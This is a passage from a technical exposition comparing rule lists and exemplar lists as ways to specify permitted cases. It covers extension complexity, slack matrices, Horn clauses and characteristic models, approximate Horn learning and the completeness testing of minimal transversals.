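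Listing all the necessary rules or all the corners still requires carrying out the translation. Deciding whether a rule list permits anything that an exemplar list forbids also remains hard, by Freund and Orlin's theorem from the previous section. Weights don't help, because a single linear program finds weights for a single point, and the question is whether weights exist for every point the rules permit.

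### Naming conditions in logic

Auxiliary variables can also shorten yes/no rules. Suppose each of n departments has two signatories, and a payment may go ahead if both signatories of at least one department have signed. Let aᵢ and bᵢ stand for the two signatures in department i. A *clause* states that at least one of several conditions holds, where each condition is a variable or its negation. With two departments, the rule takes four clauses: "a₁ or a₂", "a₁ or b₂", "b₁ or a₂" and "b₁ or b₂". With n departments, it takes 2ⁿ clauses, one for each way of choosing one signatory from every department.

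No shorter set of clauses over these variables expresses the rule. The rule forbids all 2ⁿ cases in which exactly one signatory in every department has signed, and no clause can rule out two of them at once. If two of these cases differ in department 1, a₁ and b₁ are each true in one case and false in the other, so a clause that is false in both cases cannot mention either variable. That clause would also be false if both signatories of department 1 had signed, with the other departments unchanged, so it would forbid a payment that the rule allows.

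Let pᵢ stand for the condition that department i has signed in full. The rules become "at least one pᵢ is true" and, for each department, "if pᵢ then aᵢ" and "if pᵢ then bᵢ". That makes 2n + 1 clauses, or 41 for twenty departments, the same as for the shared budget.

These clauses allow pᵢ to be false even when both signatories of department i have signed. This doesn't change which payments go ahead, but it does affect counting. With two departments and all four signatures, three choices of p₁ and p₂ satisfy the clauses, so a program that counts satisfying assignments would count one case three times. Adding "if aᵢ and bᵢ then pᵢ" for each department defines pᵢ as true exactly when both have signed, and brings the total to 3n + 1 clauses. In the 1960s Tseitin used definitions of this kind to convert any logic circuit into clauses whose total length is proportional to the size of the circuit.

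Defining each auxiliary variable matters more in logic than in geometry. If the rules are linear inequalities, a linear program quickly finds values for the auxiliary variables or shows that there are none. If the rules are arbitrary clauses, finding the values can be as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, so even testing one case may be slow. When each auxiliary variable has a definition, a program can calculate its value instead of searching for it.

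### Extension complexity and the slack matrix

The *extension complexity* of a polytope is the smallest number of inequalities in any extended formulation of it. It is at most the number of facets, because an ordinary rule list is an extended formulation with no auxiliary variables. It is also at most the number of corners, because the weights on the corners can serve as auxiliary variables, with one inequality per weight to keep it nonnegative.

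Yannakakis found an exact formula for it in 1991. Suppose two settings x and y each range from −1 to 1 and may differ by at most 1. The permitted region is a hexagon with six rules and six corners. Its *slack matrix* records how much room each corner leaves under each rule:

| Corner | x ≤ 1 | x − y ≤ 1 | −y ≤ 1 | −x ≤ 1 | y − x ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
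| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The regular hexagon has the same slack matrix, and *Lifts of convex sets and cone factorizations* (2011) shows how to build all six rows from only five:

| Row | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
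| u₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₅ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for (1, 0), for example, is u₁ + u₃, and the row for (−1, −1) is u₄ + 2u₅. The *nonnegative rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of rows whose multiples can be added to give every row of the matrix, with no negative numbers in the rows or the multipliers. Yannakakis proved that the extension complexity of a polytope equals the nonnegative rank of its slack matrix, a result called the *factorization theorem*.

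To describe the hexagon using the five rows, we introduce nonnegative auxiliary variables w₁ to w₅ and require the slacks at (x, y) to equal w₁u₁ + … + w₅u₅. The first column gives the equation 1 − x = w₂ + w₅, the second gives 1 − x + y = 2w₂ + w₄, and the other four work the same way. The right-hand sides cannot be negative, so every point that satisfies the equations also satisfies the six original rules. Every corner is still permitted, because we can set the auxiliary variables to the multipliers that produce its row. For (1, 0), w₁ and w₃ are 1 and the rest are 0. The description has five inequalities, one for each auxiliary variable, instead of six.

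The converse also holds. In any extended formulation with r inequalities, each original rule is a combination of those inequalities with nonnegative coefficients. Each corner, together with suitable values for the auxiliary variables, has a slack in each inequality. Each entry of the slack matrix is the sum of one rule's coefficients multiplied by one corner's slacks, so the matrix has nonnegative rank at most r.

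Whether a shorter description exists depends on the exact positions of the corners, not only on which sides meet at which corners. The hexagon with corners (0, −1), (1, −1), (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 2) and (−1, 0) needs all six inequalities even with auxiliary variables. Computing the nonnegative rank is hard in general, so the theorem is more useful for proofs than for finding short descriptions in practice. Even recognizing a slack matrix may be hard. According to *Which Nonnegative Matrices Are Slack Matrices?* (2013), this is equivalent to checking whether a list of inequalities and a list of corners describe the same polytope, the verification problem from the previous section.

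### Regions with no short extended formulation

The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. Each tour is a corner of the problem's polytope, and its coordinate for each pair of cities is 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 otherwise. Attempts to prove P = NP in 1986 and 1987 used a polynomial-size linear program for this problem. The program was so large and complicated that the error was hard to find directly. A linear program for the problem is symmetric if relabeling the cities only relabels the variables. Yannakakis proved that every symmetric linear program for the problem has exponential size, so the proposed program, which was symmetric, had to be wrong.

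Fiorini, Massar and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization*, removed the symmetry condition. They proved that the extension complexity of the traveling salesman polytope is at least 2^(c√n) for some positive constant c and all large enough n. The proof does not assume that P and NP differ.

The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, so a long description is perhaps no surprise. But Edmonds's algorithm finds the best perfect matching, a division of n people into pairs, in polynomial time. The matchings are the corners of a polytope with one coordinate for each possible pair. Its rules are that no coordinate is negative, that the coordinates involving each person add up to 1, and that for every group of odd size, the coordinates of pairs with one member inside the group and one outside add up to at least 1. Without the last kind of rule,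 the description would allow points that are not averages of matchings. For example, if six people are divided into two trios, with a coordinate of 1/2 for every pair within a trio and 0 for every other pair, each person's coordinates add up to 1. But this point is not an average of matchings, because every matching has to pair someone from one trio with someone from the other.

There are exponentially many odd groups, and the list of rules stays exponentially long even with auxiliary variables. Rothvoss (2013) proved a lower bound of 2^Ω(n) on its length in *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity*, and the result also raised the traveling salesman bound to the same level. Yet a polynomial-time algorithm can test any point and, if the point is not permitted, return a rule that it breaks. A specification can therefore be easy to apply even though every complete list of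 linear rules for it is exponentially long.

Rothvoss's proof uses the slack matrix. The slack of an odd group under a matching is the number of matched pairs with exactly one member in the group, minus 1. A short factorization would express the matrix as a sum of a few simple blocks. About n⁴ blocks, one for each two pairs with no person in common, cover all the positive entries. But an entry of k lies in k(k + 1)/2 of these blocks, when the total should be k. Rothvoss showed that every small collection of blocks puts too much weight on the large entries.

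Most polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates need long descriptions. *Some 0/1 polytopes need exponential size extended formulations* (Rothvoss, 2018) uses a counting argument to show that some need roughly 2^(n/2) inequalities in n dimensions. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of such points, and far fewer short systems of inequalities. This holds even though the coefficients may be any real numbers, because suitably rounded coefficients still contain enough information to recover the set.

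These lower bounds apply to exact descriptions by a single linear program, and relaxing either condition can allow shorter descriptions. For any fixed k, matching has a polynomial-size description that is accurate to within a factor of 1 − 1/k, according to *The matching polytope does not admit fully-polynomial size relaxation schemes* (2014). The size becomes exponential again when the permitted error shrinks to about 1/n. In *Two Linear Programs are Better than One*, Black, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) compute the best value as the difference between the optimal values of two linear programs. They give a family of polytopes that needs exponentially many inequalities with one program but only on the order of n⁸ with two. Whether two programs are enough for matching is still open.

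Another option is to require correct answers only on whole-number inputs. In *Polynomial size linear programs for problems in P*, Avis, Bremner and colleagues (2014) turn an algorithm into inequalities by giving every intermediate result its own variable, much as Tseitin did with clauses. If y is the result of "x₁ and x₂", the inequalities are y ≥ 0, y ≤ x₁, y ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − y ≤ 1, which make y correct whenever x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1. The resulting linear program has polynomial size and determines whether a given graph has a perfect matching. This does not contradict Rothvoss's theorem, because the shadow of the new region may include fractional points outside the matching polytope.

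### Auditing rules with auxiliary variables

A shorter list is not necessarily easier to audit, because the auditor also has to understand the auxiliary variables. Some have a clear meaning. Kaibel gives an extended formulation for spanning trees, which connect all the nodes of a network without forming a loop. It has a variable for every three nodes v, w and u, which records whether the tree contains the link from v to w and whether u would end up on w's side if that link were cut. Someone who knows this can check each equation against a drawing. Someone who doesn't sees only equations relating about n³ unexplained quantities, where n is the number of nodes. The variables of Avis and colleagues are harder to understand because each stands for a step in a program, so an auditor would have to understand the program too.

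Mistakes in a short list can also do more damage. If a clerk accidentally deletes the rule −x₃ ≤ y₃ from the 41 rules for the shared budget, setting 3 can take any negative value. If the clerk deletes one of the 1,048,576 original inequalities instead, the absolute values can add up to at most 1.11 rather than 1. An auditor can catch the first mistake without knowing what y₃ means, by using linear programming to find the lowest permitted value of x₃. That value is −1 if the list is complete, and there is no lowest value if the rule is missing. But this only works for properties the auditor thinks to test.

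Like auxiliary variables, defined terms in a written policy can shorten a document, but they make each sentence depend on a definition elsewhere. The theorems in this section count linear inequalities, so they do not show how much a definition can shorten a text in ordinary language.

Auxiliary variables can shorten the combined rule list for two independent machines. Without them, the combined list is the two separate lists put together. Grande, Padrol and Sanyal conjectured that the sizes of the shortest extended formulations also add up. An AI-generated manuscript that Shitov released in early November 2026 disproved this. *Unbounded savings in the extension complexity of Cartesian products* (Liu, 2026) independently gives a counterexample with exact numbers. Its 24-dimensional polytope needs 40 inequalities in an extended formulation, but two independent copies together need 79 instead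 of 80.

The saving comes from three auxiliary quantities. Every corner can use at least two of them. One copy alone needs only two of the three, so describing two copies separately takes four. A corner from one copy and a corner from the other always have at least one usable quantity in common, so a joint description can share the same three. Liu also constructs pairs of different polytopes for which sharing saves at least a fixed fraction of the total, however large they are. The shortest description of two such machines includes variables that belong to both, so an auditor cannot split the list in two and check each machine separately.

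## Yes/no rules: Horn clauses and characteristic models

Averaging does not work for settings that are either on or off. *Reasoning With Characteristic Models* (Kautz, Kearns and Selman, 1993) compared rules with cases for such yes/no specifications. AI researchers had traditionally stored knowledge as logical formulas. Consistent formulas were hard to write and slow to reason with, so practitioners of case-based reasoning had begun to store cases and reason directly from them. The paper gave this practice a theory in which intersection is the closure rule.

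### Horn clauses and intersection

A *Horn clause* is a clause in which at most one condition is not negated. "If a and b, then c" is a Horn clause, because it means "not a, or not b, or c". "Not both a and d" is another. "a or b" is not, because neither condition is negated. Under intersection, the exemplars 1110, 0101 and 1000 also permit 0100 and 0000, and these five assignments are exactly the ones that satisfy five Horn clauses:

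- if a and b, then c
- if b and c, then a
- if c, then b
- if d, then b
- not both a and d

If two assignments satisfy a set of Horn clauses, so does their intersection. One such clause is "if a and b, then c". If a and b are both 1 in the intersection, they are 1 in both original assignments. Then c is also 1 in both, so it is 1 in the intersection. For "not both a and d", the intersection can violate the clause only if both original assignments do.

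In 1943 McKinsey proved the converse, that for any collection closed under intersection, some set of Horn clauses permits exactly that collection. If an assignment x is outside the collection, the intersection of all members that have a 1 wherever x does is itself a member, so it must have at least one extra 1. The rule "if all the variables that are 1 in x hold, then the extra one holds too" excludes x and no member. If no member has a 1 wherever x does, the rule is "the variables that are 1 in x may not all hold together".

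A *characteristic model* is a permitted assignment that cannot be obtained by intersecting other permitted ones. In the example, the characteristic models are the three original exemplars. They form the shortest exemplar list that generates every permitted assignment by intersection, just as a polytope's corners form the shortest list that generates all its points by averaging. A permitted assignment is *maximal* if no other permitted assignment has all of its 1s. Intersection never adds a 1, so every maximal assignment is characteristic. A characteristic model need not be maximal, since 1000 is characteristic although 1110 has the same 1 and two more.

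The closure can include unlisted behavior that nobody wanted. Suppose a warehouse manager lists two acceptable nights, one with the alarm on and no guard, the other with a guard and the alarm off. Their intersection is a night with neither. The manager probably meant "alarm or guard", which is not a Horn clause. If 1 instead stood for "alarm off" and "guard absent", the intersection would be a night with the alarm on and a guard present, and the manager's rule would be "not both alarm off and guard absent", which is a Horn clause. What a list permits under intersection therefore depends on which answer counts as yes.

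### Two exponential gaps

Suppose a workshop has 20 benches, each with a drill and a saw. A state of the workshop is an assignment to 40 variables, one for each machine, where 1 means that the machine is running. Kautz and colleagues proved that either kind of list can be exponentially shorter than the other, using two examples that both fit this workshop.

In one example, there are 20 benches, each with a drill and a saw, and no bench may run both at once. The rule list has 20 entries, one for each bench. When every bench is running exactly one machine, starting another would break a rule, so that state is maximal and must be on the exemplar list. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such states. The list needs no others, because any permitted state with an idle bench is the intersection of two other permitted states, one with the drill running there and one with the saw.

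In the other example, at least one bench must be idle. Each clause names one machine from every bench and forbids those 20 machines from all running together. There are 2²⁰ such clauses, one for each way to choose the machines. No shorter set of clauses expresses this rule, because it is the payment rule from the previous section with yes and no swapped.

Each idle bench needs only a short exemplar list. If bench 1 is idle, the other 38 machines may run in any combination, and the 39 states with at most one of them switched off generate all the other combinations by intersection. Kautz and colleagues count three states for each of the 19 other benches (both machines on, only the drill on, only the saw on), which gives at most 20 × 19 × 3 = 1,140 characteristic models across the 20 choices of idle bench. For each choice, this counts the state with all 38 machines on 19 times, once per other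 bench. Without the repeats, there are 20 × 39 = 780.

Auxiliary variables close this gap, as they did for the payment rule. With one variable per bench meaning "this bench is in use", 41 Horn clauses are enough.

### Why some exemplar lists are short

Khardon and Roth (1994), in *Reasoning with Models*, explained the difference between the two examples. Suppose we write a specification as a list of alternatives, each of which fixes some variables and leaves the rest free. The idle-bench rule has 20 alternatives: bench 1 is idle, or bench 2 is idle, and so on. For the rule against running both machines, each alternative has to specify one machine that is off for each bench, so there are 2²⁰ alternatives. Khardon and Roth proved that a Horn specification with n variables has at most n + 1 times as many characteristic models as alternatives. For the idle-bench rule, the limit is 41 × 20 = 820,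 slightly above the actual 780.

A specification with a long list of alternatives can still have a short exemplar list. Suppose ten rooms each have nine heaters and a fan, and each room's fan must be on whenever all nine heaters in that room are on. This example, an instance of another construction by Khardon and Roth, takes ten rules and 181 exemplars: the state with everything on, 90 states with one heater off, and 90 with one heater and the fan in the same room off. It has ten billion alternatives, because each alternative combines one of ten conditions for every room: either the fan is on or a particular heater is off.

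| Specification | Rules | Characteristic models | Alternatives | Permitted assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bench runs both machines | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |
| At least one bench is idle | 1,048,576 | 780 | 20 | 1,096,024,843,375 |
| The fan runs if all nine heaters do | 10 | 181 | 10,000,000,000 | about 1.26 × 10³⁰ |

For someone who has a complete list of permitted assignments and wants a compact one, Kautz and colleagues suggest generating the rules and the characteristic models in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and stopping when the smaller list is complete. This takes about twice as long as running only the process that finishes first. However, the last column of the table shows that a complete list of permitted assignments is often far too long to write down. Someone who has only the rules must translate them directly, and no known algorithm for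 this is always fast relative to the length of the result.

The advice also doesn't help if both lists are long, which can happen here as it can with polytopes. Suppose one workshop may not run both machines at any bench, while a second workshop of the same size must keep a bench idle. Specifying both workshops together takes more than a million rules or more than 20 million exemplars. A mixed specification again needs far fewer entries, in this case 800.

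### Checking cases and properties against exemplars

Checking a single case against an exemplar list takes little work. Suppose the exemplars are 1110, 0101 and 1000 and the candidate is 0100. We collect every exemplar that has a 1 wherever the candidate does, which gives 1110 and 0101, and intersect them. The result is 0100, which matches the candidate, so it is permitted. For the candidate 0010, the only exemplar with a 1 in that position is 1110, which doesn't match the candidate, so 0010 is forbidden.

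The test works without generating the closure. An exemplar that lacks one of the candidate's 1s cannot be part of an intersection that produces the candidate. All the other exemplars can be included, because each has every 1 in the candidate, so intersecting them cannot remove any of those 1s. For the idle-bench list, the test reads at most 780 × 40 = 31,200 zeros and ones, although the closure has over a trillion members.

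When a candidate fails, the test also gives a rule that the candidate breaks. In 0010 only c is 1, but every exemplar with c also has a and b, so the rule is "if c, then a and b". Linear programming does the same for polytopes when it finds an inequality that a forbidden point violates. Testing each exemplar against the others also shows which ones are redundant, and removing those leaves the characteristic models.

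An auditor may want to know whether a property holds in every permitted case. If the property is a Horn clause, checking the exemplars is enough, because intersection preserves Horn clauses. For other properties, it may not be enough. As an earlier section showed, "a or b" holds in all three exemplars but fails in 0000. Kautz and colleagues handle such a property by removing unnegated conditions until only one is left, which turns "a or b" into two stronger properties, "a" and "b". The original property holds in every permitted case exactly when at least one of the stronger ones holds in every exemplar. Since "a" fails in 0101 and "b" fails in 1000, "a or b" does not hold in every permitted case. The property "if d, then a or b" does, because one of its stronger properties, "if d, then b", holds in all three exemplars.

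This method is reliable because intersecting exemplars combines their violations. If one exemplar violates "if d, then a" and another violates "if d, then b", then d is 1 in both, a is 0 in the first, and b is 0 in the second. Their intersection has d as 1 and both a and b as 0, so it violates "if d, then a or b". A clause with k conditions has at most k of these stronger versions, so the audit takes at most k passes through the list.

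### Finding explanations

Checking a property is also fast with rules, but the two forms differ when the task is to find an explanation. An explanation of an observation is a set of assumptions, none of them superfluous, that is consistent with the specification and, together with it, implies the observation. Mechanics and doctors look for such explanations when they diagnose a fault or an illness.

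Given the characteristic models, the algorithm of Kautz and colleagues has four steps:

1. Pick an exemplar in which the observation holds.
2. Adopt every available assumption that is 1 in that exemplar.
3. Check whether these assumptions imply the observation. The implication is a Horn clause, so it is enough to check each exemplar. If it fails, go back to step 1 with another exemplar.
4. Drop assumptions one at a time as long as the implication still holds.

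Suppose the available assumptions are a and b, and the observation is c. Among the exemplars 1110, 0101 and 1000, c holds only in 1110, so the algorithm adopts both a and b. "If a and b, then c" holds in all three exemplars. The explanation needs both assumptions, because 1000 has a without c and 0101 has b without c.

The algorithm always finds an explanation if one exists. In that case, some permitted assignment makes both the explanation and the observation true. Changing 0s to 1s for as long as the rules allow produces a maximal assignment, which is on the list. The assumptions set to 1 in that assignment include the explanation, so they also imply the observation.

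With Horn clauses instead of exemplars, the task is NP-complete because some assumptions may exclude one another, so we have to choose among them. If every rule has the form "if these, then that", we can adopt all the assumptions at once, check that the observation follows, and then drop any that are unnecessary.

That choice can be as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, because any formula made of clauses can be encoded as rules and an observation to explain. Each variable x gets two assumptions, "x is true" and "x is false", which may not both hold. Each clause gets a marker, and any assumption that makes the clause true implies that marker. All the markers together imply the observation. The observation then has an explanation exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

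This specification contains a "never both" rule for every variable of the formula, so it has exponentially many characteristic models, like the workshop where no bench may run both machines. The fast algorithm for exemplars therefore does not give a fast way to solve NP-complete problems. Khardon concludes that the hardness of finding explanations does not prove that computing the characteristic models is NP-hard.

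Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025) proved in *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* that, if the strong exponential-time hypothesis is true, no algorithm for explaining observations from the clauses can run in less than about 1.2599ⁿ steps in general, where n is the number of variables. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm for satisfiability is exponentially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. At that rate of 1.2599ⁿ, the time doubles with every three variables. Someone with many observations to explain may therefore do better to translate the rules into characteristic models once, if the resulting list is not too long.

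### Combining two specifications

Rule lists are easier to combine than exemplar lists. If two departments each have a rule list and a case must satisfy both, we put the lists together. If they have exemplar lists instead, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the characteristic models of the combined specification from the two lists unless P = NP, as Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri proved in *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*.

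In a small case of their construction, there are 20 pairs of actions and a flag for each pair. One department's list has 40 exemplars, each with one action and its pair's flag at 0 and everything else at 1. In the closure of this list, a flag is 0 exactly when at least one action in its pair is 0. The other department's list also has 40 exemplars, each with one action and all the flags at 0. A case that satisfies both specifications must have every flag at 0, and therefore at least one action at 0 in every pair. This is "never both" for 20 pairs again, so combining the two lists of 40 exemplars produces a list of 1,048,576. Gogic and colleagues also showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether the combined specification permits an assignment with more than a given number of 1s.

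### Approximate rule lists

If a list of cases is not closed under intersection, the tightest Horn rule list permits every case in the closure. That rule list can be exponentially long, as the idle bench shows, so it may be worth accepting a shorter one that permits somewhat more cases.

Dechter and Pearl proposed limiting every clause to k conditions. For a fixed k, the number of possible clauses is polynomial in the number of variables, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best approximation. But Kautz and colleagues proved that this approximation can be nearly useless. Suppose a machine has thirty actions and may take at most two at once. The exact rule list has 4,060 clauses, one for every three actions, and permits 466 assignments. If clauses are limited to two conditions, every possible Horn clause is too strict. For example, "not both x and y" forbids taking x and y together,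 and "if x, then y" forbids taking x alone, but the machine may do either. The approximation therefore has no rules and permits all 1,073,741,824 assignments.

Kautz and colleagues instead propose a randomized algorithm that puts no limit on clause length. It builds on a learning method by Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, which starts with an empty rule list and revises it in response to counterexamples. The randomized algorithm first checks that the current rules permit all the exemplars. It then draws random assignments and uses the intersection test described above to look for one that the rules permit but that is outside the closure. When it finds one, it adds or sharpens a rule. If a whole round of draws produces none, it stops.

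For the exemplars 1110, 0101 and 1000, the draw 1001 leads to the rule "not both a and d", because no exemplar has both. The draw 0010 leads to "if c, then a and b", and 0001 leads to "if d, then b". These three rules still permit one incorrect assignment, 1100. If the algorithm draws it, it adds "if a and b, then c", and the rule list is exact. The learning method also intersects new counterexamples with earlier ones where it can, which makes the rules more general and keeps the list short.

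The user sets two small numbers in advance, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final rules permit everything in the closure and wrongly permit at most a fraction ε of all 2ⁿ assignments. The running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the lengths of both lists, 1/ε and 1/δ. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2017) gives a formula for the number of draws in a closely related algorithm. The i-th round needs (i − log₂ δ)/ε draws, rounded up. If ε and δ are both 1 percent, that is 765 draws in the first round and 1,665 in the tenth.

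Their version needs no list of exemplars, only someone or something that can tell whether a given case is permitted, but it can err in both directions. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2018) presents a later method that finds approximate rules by questioning an expert. Attribute exploration, an older procedure for such interviews, may ask a number of questions exponential in the length of the resulting rule list.

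*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) used a language model in place of the expert. Four BERT and RoBERTa models filled in the missing pronoun in sentences that gave a person's occupation, continent and period of birth. Each assignment also included a gender, and it counted as permitted if the model's pronoun matched. The set of cases that a neural network permits is rarely closed under intersection, so the original learning method may never stop, because the same forbidden case in the closure can keep coming back as a counterexample. Blum and colleagues changed the method to exclude such a case with a separate, non-Horn rule.

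With up to 200 rounds of random draws, all ten runs on every model produced five rules in common: a nurse is not male, and a priest, mathematician, footballer or banker is not female. In runs with half as many rounds, rules that mentioned time or place almost never appeared in more than three of ten runs. All these rules describe the models' actual predictions rather than the desired ones.

### What a small share of errors allows

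The guarantee depends only on the number of wrongly permitted assignments, regardless of how serious they are or how often they occur. In the workshop example, at least one bench must be idle. If each machine were on or off at random, all 20 benches would be in use only 0.3 percent of the time. An empty rule list therefore meets a 1 percent error limit, and with 765 draws the algorithm has about a 9 percent chance of returning one after the first round. But in a busy workshop, all the benches may be in use most of the day, and the empty list would permit this even though the rule was meant to prevent it.

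Long rules are the easiest to miss. A clause with k conditions excludes only one assignment in 2ᵏ, so "these 20 machines may not all run together" excludes fewer than one in a million. Omitting that rule hardly changes the error, even if running all 20 together would start a fire. Lowering ε until no errors are possible is impractical, because with 40 variables ε would have to be below one in a trillion, and the number of draws grows in proportion to 1/ε.

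Researchers also disagree about what makes an approximation good. Blum and colleagues quote Dechter and Pearl's view that any Horn approximation is "bound to be very poor" if the closure is much larger than the original list. Kautz and colleagues consider a list of n cases whose closure has 2^(n/2) members. For n = 40, the closure adds more than 26,000 assignments for every case on the list, which would be poor by Dechter and Pearl's standard. Yet the additions make up less than a millionth of all assignments, an error that Kautz and colleagues call "vanishingly small". Dechter and Pearl's standard seems more relevant for a safety specification, although both standards treat all errors as equally serious.

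A user who knows which combinations are dangerous can at least protect against those. A rule that forbids certain conditions from all holding together is a Horn clause, so the user can check whether the closure satisfies it in one pass through the exemplars. If it does, the user can add it to the approximate rules without forbidding anything that should be permitted. The approximate rules may still permit dangerous combinations that nobody checked.

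### Beyond Horn clauses

Khardon and Roth extended characteristic models to all yes/no specifications. Their method uses a set of reference assignments, called a *basis*, chosen so that each clause of the specification has at least one reference that violates it. For each reference, the exemplar list includes the nearest permitted assignments. A permitted assignment is nearest if no other permitted assignment differs from the reference in only some of the same places. A candidate is permitted if, for every reference, some exemplar differs from the reference only in places where the candidate does too.

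For Horn clauses over n variables, n + 1 references are enough: the assignment with all 1s and the n assignments with a single 0. The assignment with all 1s violates every clause of the form "these may not all hold together", and the assignment with a 0 only at c violates every clause of the form "if these hold, then c". Khardon and Roth proved that the resulting exemplars are the characteristic models that intersection gives.

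More references allow finer distinctions. No set of Horn clauses permits only 1110, 0101 and 1000, but adding 0000 to the references makes it possible to specify exactly that set. The nearest permitted assignments to 0000 are 1000 and 0101, so every candidate must now contain all the 1s of at least one of them. This rules out 0100 and 0000, leaving only the three exemplars. The exemplar list has not changed, so the references act as a closure rule, and the author has to state them along with the exemplars.

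The number of references stays manageable for rules somewhat more general than Horn clauses. If each clause may have up to two unnegated conditions, such as "if a, then b or c", the references are all the assignments with at most two 0s. With 40 variables, there are 821 of these, compared with 41 for Horn clauses. The limit on the number of exemplars is again the number of references times the number of alternatives. Finding explanations also still takes time polynomial in the length of the exemplar list, as long as the references include the n + 1 used for Horn clauses.

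Checking properties is less reliable than with Horn lists. The trick of removing unnegated conditions no longer works in general, so for each clause the auditor wants to check, at least one reference must violate it. In one of Khardon and Roth's examples, seven exemplars represent 12 permitted assignments to four variables. All seven satisfy "if x₁ and x₃, then x₂", so the check wrongly accepts the rule, even though the permitted assignment 1010 violates it. Adding 1010 as a reference puts it on the exemplar list and corrects the answer. In general, though, computing the extra exemplars for a new reference is hard.

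## Testing whether a list of minimal examples is complete

Some specifications only set minimums. Suppose a plant has three technicians, and every shift must include at least one of technicians 1 and 2 to restart the pumps, at least one of 2 and 3 to run the boiler, and at least one of 1 and 3 to answer alarms. The rule list is the family {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3}. Adding people to a permitted shift never breaks these rules, so an exemplar list needs only the permitted shifts where removing any one person would break a rule. The closure rule then permits any shift that contains a listed one.

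A *transversal* of a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family. It is a *minimal transversal* if removing any of its members would leave it without a member of some set. Here no technician can cover a shift alone, because each is missing from one of the rules, but any two can. The minimal transversals are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, which happen to be the same sets as the rules.

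The two lists usually differ, and one can be far longer than the other. For example, twenty separate pairs of technicians have 1,048,576 minimal transversals, for the same reason that the payment rule with twenty departments needed that many clauses.

*Dualization* means listing all the minimal transversals of a family. If no rule contains another, dualizing the result gives back the original rules, so the same program can translate in both directions. Hörmann and Schirneck (2026), in *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial*, mention an application in biology, where researchers look for sets of proteins whose inhibition blocks every path between two points in a network. They want all the minimal sets so they can screen them for side effects.

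The corresponding decision task is to determine whether two given lists match. It has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when dualization has an output-polynomial one. Given a dualization program, we can run it on the first list with a time limit based on the lists' combined length. The lists match exactly when the program finishes within the limit and prints the second list. Conversely, given a test for completeness, we can dualize by starting with an empty list and adding a missing transversal after each failed test until the list is complete.

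### Detecting an omission

Suppose someone deletes {1,3} from the exemplar list, leaving {1,2} and {2,3}. Both remaining entries are correct, so checking them one at a time won't show that a set is missing. The list is incomplete exactly when some shift satisfies every rule but contains no listed set.

A shift that contains neither {1,2} nor {2,3} must leave out someone from each. Leaving out technician 2 does both, and the remaining shift {1,3} satisfies all three rules, so the list is incomplete. If a shift found this way included people it didn't need, we could remove them one by one until we reached a missing minimal transversal. With {1,3} back on the list, a shift that contains no listed set has at most one technician, who cannot satisfy every rule alone, so the full list is complete.

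Trying every shift works for three technicians, but with sixty there are more than 10¹⁸ possible shifts. In 1996 Fredman and Khachiyan published two much faster algorithms, known as A and B. Both divide the question into smaller ones. *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals*, by Eiter, Gottlob and Makino, describes the steps of each algorithm.

One of the quick checks at the start of Algorithm A is a counting argument. Suppose we toss a coin for each technician to decide who works. The probability of breaking a rule with s members is 2⁻ˢ, as is the probability that every member of a listed set of size s works. If the list is complete, every shift either breaks a rule or contains a listed set, so these probabilities must add up to at least 1. A smaller total proves that the list is incomplete. Here the three rules contribute 3/4 and the two listed sets 1/2,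 so the total is 1.25 and the check does not detect the omission.

The algorithm then picks an element and considers the shifts with and without it. For technician 2, this gives two smaller questions:

- **With technician 2**, the only rule left is {1,3}. The listed sets shrink to {1} and {3}, which are exactly its minimal transversals.
- **Without technician 2**, the rules shrink to {1}, {3} and {1,3}, and the last is redundant. No listed set fits into such a shift, so the exemplar list is empty. But {1,3} satisfies the rules, so it is missing.

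### Why the split uses a frequent element

Splitting is fast only if the questions shrink quickly. Fredman and Khachiyan measured a question by its *volume*, the number of rules multiplied by the number of listed sets. If an element appears in a fraction ε of the rules, requiring it removes those rules and reduces the volume by at least a fraction ε. Forbidding it removes every listed set that contains it, but there may be only one such set.

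The counting check guarantees that a frequent element exists. Suppose the two lists have n sets in total. If every set had more than log₂ n members, each would contribute less than 1/n, the total would be below 1, and the lists would fail the check. Some set must therefore have at most log₂ n members. Every set in the other list shares a member with it, because a transversal must meet every rule, so at least one member of this small set appears in at least 1/log₂ n of the sets in the other list.

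Algorithm A always splits on such an element. It runs in time N^O(log² N), where N is the combined length of the two lists, because along any chain of splits the volume can shrink by the larger factor only about log² N times before nothing is left to split.

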